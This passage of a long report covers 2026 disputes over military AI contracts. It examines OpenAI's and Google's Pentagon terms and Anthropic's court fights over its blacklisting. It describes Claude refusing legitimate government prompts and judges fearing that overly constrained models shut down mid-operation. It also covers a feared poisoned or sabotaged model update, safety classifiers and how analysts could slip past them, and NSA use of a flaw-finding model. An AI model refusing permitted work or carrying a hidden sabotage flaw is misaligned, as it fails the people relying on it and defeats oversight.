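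Altman opposed the designation. He told the Pentagon that it would chill the department's relationship with the tech industry, Metz reports. He also wrote to his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Briefly's *Scoop* summarises other internal messages, in which he found it strange to be working so hard to "save" a company whose chief executive had, in his view, spent years trying to destroy OpenAI.

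Altman may well have been sincere, but his deal weakened Anthropic, whose best argument for a compromise was that the Pentagon had no alternative. OpenAI also believed that antitrust law stopped it from consulting Anthropic about terms, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi, which relies partly on private sources. Michael therefore knew what both companies would accept, but neither company knew the other's terms.

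### What the published clauses restrict

OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February and added wording about surveillance on 2 March. Both versions are in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Term | Does it restrict the Pentagon more than existing law? |
|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | No |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No |
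| Testing of autonomous weapons under the January 2023 directive | Only if the Pentagon later weakens the directive |
| Handling of private information under the Fourth Amendment and other listed laws | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added 2 March) | Probably, depending on what "surveillance" means |
| No use by the NSA or other Pentagon intelligence agencies (affirmed 2 March) | Yes, until the two sides sign a new agreement |
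| Cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's own safeguards, cleared OpenAI staff | Yes, if the contract is as OpenAI describes it |

The weapons clause applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to control every weapon. If senior officials approve a drone that picks its own targets, no rule requires human control of that drone, so the clause does not cover it. Altman described his principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. This is weaker than requiring human control, because a commander can be responsible for a drone's attack without having chosen or even seen the target.

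Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, objected to the word "direct". She thought it could allow an OpenAI model to be part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model did not make the final decision.

The testing requirement is a little more useful because it cites the directive by date. If the Pentagon dropped its testing rules, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 standard still applied to its models. Almost all the legal opinions thezvi had seen rejected OpenAI's broader claim that the contract locks in every relevant rule as it stood at signing.

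On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's deal mostly listed laws the Pentagon already had to obey, though it also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Data that a broker will sell to any advertiser is arguably not private, so the Pentagon could still have bought and analysed it, as Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military could use public information only for authorised national security missions, but Anthropic's complaint was that those missions could include analysing such data in bulk.

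### The revision of 2 March

Altman spent much of that weekend answering critics on X, then asked Michael to rework the contract. He told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on Friday and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a second sentence, "the Department understands" this restriction to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information.

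The Pentagon made a considerable concession to OpenAI on commercial data about Americans, the issue over which its talks with Anthropic had broken down on 27 February. According to The Atlantic, as summarised by The Decoder, Hegseth's team had been ready that morning to drop the phrase "as appropriate", which had weakened its earlier promises. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In return it wanted a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, and the Pentagon refused. Three days later the Pentagon agreed to wording for OpenAI that seems to cover much of that data.

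Lawyers disagreed about how much the wording achieves. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thought it an improvement that went beyond current law, provided the Pentagon acted in good faith. But he also described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around it. Suppose an analyst asks a model who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March. The lawyer could argue that:

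- "surveillance" has its technical meaning under FISA, which concerns intercepting communications, so searching purchased records does not count;
- "tracking" and "monitoring" mean following someone over time, so a single search is neither.

A lawyer consulted by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard also objected that the ban applies only where "consistent with applicable laws", which can change, and that the word "intentionally" excludes careless or reckless surveillance. Metz adds that the Pentagon could still analyse data on Americans that it picked up while monitoring foreigners.

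Carson's hypothetical lawyer would struggle to win in court, because the clause explicitly mentions purchased data and would forbid very little if searching that data never counted. But the dispute might never reach court, because OpenAI would first have to find out about a search on a classified network.

It is also unclear whether the final contract contains this wording. The two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it when Axios reported the change. In July, Senator Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were still the same as on 28 February.

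### Limits that depend on OpenAI's own controls

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on its control of the running system. It claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances overseeing the work.

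The cloud limit is supposed to rule out autonomous weapons, which OpenAI says would need a model on an "edge" device such as the drone itself. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Anthropic considered a cloud-only rule during its own talks but rejected it because drones in combat can connect to distant servers and the Pentagon is working to bring cloud computing closer to the battlefield. The rule probably still excludes some weapons, such as a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link.

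The safety stack matters more, because it could block uses that the contract allows. thezvi disputes that the stack was new, reporting that Anthropic's Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers working with the military. But Anthropic later told a court that it could not alter a deployed model or monitor its use. If OpenAI can really update its classifiers at any time, it has an important power that Anthropic lacked.

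The main uncertainty in the agreement is whether OpenAI may use that power against lawful requests. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes". According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought so hard over that phrase because they believed that a developer that accepted it could no longer deliberately block lawful uses.

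Before the announcement, Altman told his staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI has not published a clause to that effect. Trump's June memorandum, which limits companies' control over military AI, also makes the arrangement less secure.

Even a classifier that OpenAI fully controls would miss some violations. An analyst could remove the names from two lists and ask the model only to match the rows. Nothing in the request would show that the people were Americans. Cleared staff might notice, but the national security lawyer who advised Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let them participate meaningfully in sensitive work.

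OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it discovered a breach. Alan Rozenshtein told Metz that OpenAI could also sue for damages but could not force the government to keep its promises. Altman admitted on X that he worried about a future dispute over what was legal. "If we have to take on that fight we will," he wrote, "but it clearly exposes us to some risk."

### Objections inside OpenAI

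Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 7 March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security (Oreskovic, 2026). But she objected to how quickly the company had decided, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026).

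By then the revision had addressed part of her complaint, but it did not change the weapons clause. Altman had also told staff on 3 March that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* quotes him telling employees who might approve of the Iran strike and disapprove of the Venezuela operation, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

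Amodei had also said that operational decisions belonged to the military. But Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude two categories of use, whereas OpenAI wanted to design the system and let the Pentagon choose among lawful uses.

### The eight companies of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. News reports disagree on whether it signed seven companies or eight because it first listed seven and added Oracle hours later, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains. The current version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight:

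- SpaceX, which includes xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6 and the more restricted Level 7. The announcement does not mention surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other safety term.

The eight companies supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model by July, when Warren wrote to ask Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen it. She also asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether any had received language the Pentagon had denied Anthropic.

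xAI's agreement is older than the ban, since press reports of it appeared on 23 February. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include some "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He called this the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He did not explain what xAI's mechanisms were. His comparison also predates OpenAI's revision, so xAI may not have the clause on purchased data.

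Even less is known about what Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle agreed to. For these companies, the technical arrangements could matter more than the contracts. Nvidia publishes some models that anyone can download and run. If the Pentagon installed one on its own servers, Nvidia could not update the safeguards or see how the military used it.

### Google's terms

More is public about Google's agreement because of a leak. The Information reported the agreement on 28 April. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

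*Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, has the fullest quotation from Google's terms. Under them, Google's system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate" oversight and control by people. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's revision, and a court might not treat it as binding. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the terms would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control. "Appropriate" is as vague here as it is in the Pentagon's weapons directive.

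The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its own settings and filters. Google's written limits are vaguer than OpenAI's, and Google apparently gave up the technical control that OpenAI treats as its main protection.

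Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for these purposes "without appropriate human oversight". A spokesperson also emphasized the company's work on logistics, translation and cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

More than 600 Google employees, many of them at its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expressing concern about classified military work, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported more than 560 signatures when the letter appeared, hours before news of the deal.

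Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had drafted alternative contract terms, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed, but he writes that Google never evaluated them. He explains his departure in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. A Google director had resigned over the contracts in June (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), and the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

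The protest has since become a labour dispute. On 12 November two unions asked a British arbitration body to order a ballot on union recognition at DeepMind, which would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). No change to the contract has been made public. In February, however, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports.

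### The agreements compared

| Company | Limit stated | Who interprets it | Does it survive a change in law? | What the developer can do on a breach | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lawful purposes; no intentional domestic surveillance; weapons limits that follow Pentagon policy | The Pentagon first; OpenAI in practice, if its safeguards may block lawful uses | OpenAI says yes; clearly so only for weapons testing | Terminate, and perhaps sue for damages | Extracts, and redacted papers |
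| Google | Lawful government purposes; "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | Apparently the Pentagon | No sign that it does | Unknown; no veto over lawful decisions | Leaked quotations only |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Existing legal authorities and unspecified safety mechanisms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

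The redacted papers in OpenAI's row come from The Intercept, which in September was still waiting for the other companies' classified agreements.

### Similar protection, or weaker terms?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that it got what Anthropic wanted in a form the Pentagon could accept. The military could hardly let a supplier judge its operations, but it could buy a system whose maker had built in limits. OpenAI obtained a restriction on purchased data within days of the Pentagon refusing to give Anthropic one.

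This defence fails on autonomous weapons, because the clause forbids only what the Pentagon already forbids itself and the cloud rule does not rule out remote control. The defence is much more plausible on surveillance, but OpenAI's assurances deserve some caution because the company said on 28 February that it was confident the deal could not enable mass surveillance, and two days later it was adding language to close a gap. OpenAI accepted a weaker contract than Anthropic sought, and its technical controls might not make up the difference.

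It is less clear that the ban pushed OpenAI into this. xAI signed before the ban, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The ban gave Altman some leverage, because the Pentagon was losing its only model on classified networks and OpenAI was one of very few companies that could supply a replacement. That may explain why Michael agreed so quickly to reopen a signed deal.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, was still puzzled that the Pentagon would accept this language when it had just tried to ruin Anthropic for requesting something similar. A Pentagon official told Axios that OpenAI had been willing to have a reasonable discussion, while Anthropic had "personal vendettas". This suggests that the Pentagon's relationship with each company mattered as well as the wording. The Pentagon's lawyers may also have read the new clause as narrowly as Carson feared.

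The ban on Anthropic may affect OpenAI more in future. OpenAI can terminate its contract if the Pentagon breaches it, but after seeing Anthropic banned for falling out with the Pentagon, it might tolerate a doubtful use that it would otherwise have refused.

Google signed two months later and, as far as outsiders can tell, on worse terms. By then the Pentagon had agreements with both OpenAI and xAI, so it needed Google less. Officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. Each developer that signed made the next one easier to replace, though Google may also have received less because it asked for less.

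## Can a court stop the government from punishing a refusal?

Anthropic refused to allow "all lawful uses" and sued over the government's response. It filed two cases on 9 March 2026, won most of one at the end of August and, four weeks later, lost the other. The rulings lifted the measures that applied beyond the Pentagon's own work but left Claude excluded from that work.

### Why there were two cases

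Only the D.C. Circuit can review a FASCSA exclusion, so Anthropic challenged its FASCSA designation there, before three appeals judges and without a trial court ruling first. In Judge Lin's court in San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation, the President's use ban, and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

Lin could therefore examine the government's whole campaign, including the social media posts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a single procurement decision. But Anthropic argued in both courts that officials had retaliated against its speech and denied it due process, so the judges could reach opposite conclusions on the same constitutional questions.

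### What the Constitution forbids a customer to do

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. The rule is harder to apply when the government is a customer, because nobody has a right to a government contract and every customer turns some suppliers away.

In the leading case, the commissioners of Wabaunsee County, Kansas, ended the contract of Keen Umbehr, a rubbish hauler who had often criticised them. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a government may drop a contractor for many reasons, but not to punish him for speaking on a matter of public concern. Judges weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services well. The Court had devised this test in *Pickering*, a 1968 case about a teacher whose school board fired him for criticising it in a newspaper.

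Umbehr's case is part of a broader doctrine called unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court said Congress could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme.

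By that standard, the Pentagon's demand was probably constitutional. "All lawful uses" described the product the Pentagon wanted to buy, and Anthropic could have signed the contract and kept criticising military AI. The company's best constitutional argument was about what officials did after it refused.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group said New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing a speaker on the government's behalf. Hegseth's order to contractors looks quite similar.

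Suppose a school district buys lunches from a caterer who will not cook on Sundays. The district can replace her if it needs Sunday meals, but it cannot drop her for writing to the newspaper about its wasteful spending. Now suppose her letter instead explains why she won't cook on Sundays, and the next day the district drops her and tells all its other suppliers to stop eating at her restaurant. A judge has to ask whether the district would have done the same if she had refused quietly. It might well have replaced her, but telling suppliers to avoid her restaurant is much harder to explain as a purchasing decision.

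Judges also defer more to officials on national security, because officials know more about the dangers and may have secret evidence. The Supreme Court did so in 2010, when it upheld a ban on training or advising foreign terrorist groups. But it added that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", a line Lin quoted.

### The March injunction

On 26 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that prevents harm while a case continues. It blocked all three measures before her. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

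Lin's injunction was narrower than her language. It restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the posts, and left officials free to do anything they could lawfully have done that day. She said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other developers.

On 2 April, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. It didn't ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon may have felt little urgency because the FASCSA exclusion, which Lin had no power to review, already kept Claude out.

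### Why Lin found retaliation

On 27 August Lin gave her final ruling without a trial, on the ground that the important facts were not in dispute. Under the test that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied, Anthropic had to show that:

- it had engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

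The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had publicly discussed the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern. She cited *Vullo* to show that officials can suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships. The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. As evidence of motive, Lin relied on the timing of those actions and on officials' own words, including Michael's complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press.

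The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

The government had undermined this argument by saying in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms, although Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that it could.

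Lin also noted that the two exceptions had applied for two years without any recorded security concern. During that time, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret work. This is weaker evidence, because a customer may tolerate a restriction on a new product but object to it after coming to depend on the product. Still, it suggests that the restrictions alone had not made officials fear sabotage.

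The government also wanted Lin to use the more lenient test from Umbehr's case. She replied that officials had gone well beyond acting as a customer, since they had banned Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to shun it. The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the test covers only decisions to start, keep or end contracts. Lin added that the government would lose under the lenient test too, because a risk to military systems could not justify a ban at agencies with no role in national security.

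At the same hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no, but under Umbehr's case the answer is fairly clearly yes.

### A hearing before the punishment

Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this guarantee only if the company also loses something to which it has a legal right. Lin compared Anthropic's situation to a 1971 case about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol. The posting both shamed people and took away their right to buy alcohol. Similarly, the government had called Anthropic a danger to the country and barred it from competing for federal work.

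In a real emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing later. For example, they can freeze a suspected terrorist group's bank account before the group moves the money. Lin found no such emergency here and thought an earlier hearing would have been useful because Michael's risk assessment contained a basic mistake.

Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that this was "reasonably likely". Anthropic then gave evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was saying that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead poison a new version of Claude.

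A sabotaged update is a more realistic danger, since a developer might hide a flaw that ordinary tests would miss. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. It could have refused updates for a few weeks while it heard Anthropic's reply.

### What the statutes allowed

The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's post telling contractors to stop working with Anthropic, so the only question was whether the post counted as an order. Lin held that it did, because a cabinet secretary had issued it with immediate effect and never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it by quietly declining future contracts with companies that kept working with Anthropic.

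Lin struck down the section 3252 designation partly because she thought the statute concerned covert sabotage, and partly because of how officials had made the designation. Hegseth had declared that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered them. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation of alternatives that the law requires.

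Lin also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael's four-page memo was the government's whole case for the designation, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. She relied on a 2019 ruling in which the Supreme Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason was contrived.

The government won mainly on the President's power to issue the use ban, but Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out. She found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued final orders without legal authority. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic lost that claim against them but won on constitutional grounds.

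Lin decided to cancel the designation and Hegseth's order, and to make the protection against all three measures permanent. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction by seven days because officials had operated under the March version for five months and could not name any harm it had caused.

### What Lin left the Pentagon free to do

The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its speech, but it does not require anyone to buy Claude or accept the company's safety terms. The Pentagon can still end a contract with Anthropic by lawful means, choose other developers and demand that all of them allow "all lawful uses".

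Even that protection depends on evidence of motive. In Anthropic's case, officials had put their hostility in writing. If a contracting officer passes over a developer whose chief executive has criticised the Pentagon, the developer may never be able to prove why. A more discreet administration could probably have done Anthropic much harm without losing in court, though it would have struggled to frighten contractors without a public announcement.

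### The D.C. Circuit refuses to step in

Two days after filing its FASCSA challenge, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while it considered the challenge. The court refused on 8 April, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction.

The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk and as an urgent security interest, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They also accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during the war with Iran.

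The judges also objected that a suspension would make the government prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor. This seems overstated for direct purchases, because the Pentagon could have ended those in the usual way. The objection is stronger for Claude inside other companies' products. The Pentagon bought Maven from Palantir, for example, so it had no contract with Anthropic to cancel. Without the exclusion, it would have had to negotiate Claude's removal with each contractor.

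Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The judges had not yet decided whether the exclusion was legal, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. But the practical result was nearly as good as a victory for the Pentagon, because the exclusion stayed in force while the Pentagon replaced Claude.

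At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson thought Hegseth had spectacularly overreached.

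Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government. This imbalance shows how widely the designation had alarmed people, but it does not determine how a court rules.

### Why the majority upheld the exclusion

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under FASCSA. On their broad reading of the statute, Claude could be a risk even if no one at Anthropic planned sabotage.

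Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and trains it on a "constitution" of general principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority emphasised that these restrictions are part of the model and had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Officials therefore had some basis for fearing that Claude might refuse at a critical moment, even if Anthropic did nothing after delivering it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

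The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms had allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

Lin had considered similar incidents much less significant. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also gave little weight to the overseas operation, because Amodei had already reassured the Pentagon about it.

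Both readings of the CDC incident are reasonable. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would betray a customer, which was the question under section 3252 as Lin read it, but better evidence that a model can unexpectedly refuse legitimate work. But the CDC was not using Claude Gov, the version built for national security customers, so the incident is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a military operation.

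The majority's concern about unpredictability also applies to other developers' models. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI's classifiers might interrupt an operation at least as suddenly as a refusal by Claude would. If the possibility of a refusal is enough to justify excluding a developer, the Pentagon could probably exclude any developer that builds safeguards into its models.

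On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon considered Anthropic's response only after the exclusion had taken effect. The D.C. Circuit docket shows that Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the first notice. Anthropic then filed a second challenge, which the judges combined with the first and also rejected.

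This part of the ruling is harder to reconcile with another decision from the same court. On 18 August, in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision nine days later. The cases may differ because FASCSA expressly lets officials postpone notice in an urgent case, and the Pentagon was acting in the first days of a war. But Congress cannot authorise officials to give a company less process than the Constitution requires, so the exclusion's legality still depends on whether the urgency was real.

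The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This fits the principle that the government may decide what it buys. The Pentagon might well have excluded Anthropic for refusing even if the company had said nothing in public.

But Lin had found retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which is more specific than its support for regulation. The FASCSA case involved much of the same evidence. The Pentagon's stated reasons came largely from a memo by Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

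The two rulings are easiest to reconcile by comparing the measures each court reviewed. A refusal to accept a contract term can explain why a customer stops using a product and bars contractors from using it in that customer's work, but not why the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude or why an airline that flies troops should have to stop buying it. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the broad measures, and the majority's view for the narrow exclusion. The two courts still disagree about whether officials were punishing speech when they called Anthropic a security risk.

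### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have limited FASCSA to deceptive acts by hostile actors, so Anthropic's open restrictions would not have counted as a supply chain risk.

Her reading would leave the Pentagon plenty of ways to protect itself. An official who worries that a model will refuse orders can test it, buy another one, or require contractors to use a model without the restriction. These are ordinary remedies when a product does not do what the customer wants. The majority could reply that they are too slow when the product is already inside military software and a war has begun.

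The judges disagreed about who should decide what a supply chain risk is. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that he had stayed within his powers. That reasoning is persuasive for predictions about how Claude might behave, because the Pentagon knows more than judges do about what would happen if a model failed in combat. It is less persuasive for the meaning of "manipulate", because interpreting statutes is the judges' job, and a company would have little left to challenge if they deferred on that too.

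Politics might explain some of the difference between the courts, but probably not all of it. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the majority. But Henderson, who dissented, was also appointed by a Republican, President George H. W. Bush.

### What remained in force

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude has been in force continuously since March. Lin's decision to strike down the section 3252 designation changed very little inside the Pentagon, because FASCSA covers more of the department's systems than section 3252. Her ruling mattered much more to civilian agencies and to contractors' work for other customers.

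| Measure | What the courts decided | Effect after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The President's use ban | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out | Civilian agencies may buy Claude, or drop it for ordinary reasons |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Lin struck it down | Contractors may do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin struck it down | None |
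| FASCSA exclusion | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | The Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of Pentagon work |

It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August ruling. If it has, the Ninth Circuit could reinstate some of the measures she struck down.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the FASCSA case "en banc", meaning before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. A majority of those judges must agree. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Catholic theologians and former security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense and CIA director, urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials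 Back Anthropic*.

By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeal courts seldom grant such requests. But the dissent, the disagreement with Lin and the importance of the statute make this request stronger than most.

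A win before the full court would mainly affect future disputes, because the Pentagon had already replaced Claude by October and would not have to bring it back. If the court adopted Henderson's reading, officials could no longer use FASCSA to exclude a developer just for insisting openly on its safety terms. If the panel's ruling stands, officials can threaten exclusion again, and the next developer will know that such an exclusion has already survived a court challenge.

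## When did the government need the developer more?

In April 2026, while government lawyers were defending the blacklist in two courts, Anthropic began giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave these organisations access mostly so that they could find the flaws in their own systems before attackers did, and it named only 12 of them.

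Two unnamed sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) was also using Mythos. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks. It is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a security risk. One of the sources said use of the model was spreading within the Pentagon.

Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios story, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), but later reports support it. Judge Lin also cited the government's use of Mythos in August as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

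### Why the NSA wanted Mythos

A model that finds security flaws helps the NSA with both defense and offense, because the agency can have flaws in American networks fixed and may be able to use flaws in Chinese ones to break in. The NSA reportedly tried Mythos on its own systems first, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

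Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a US official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. The correction makes the episode less alarming, but leaves unclear how many systems Mythos got into.

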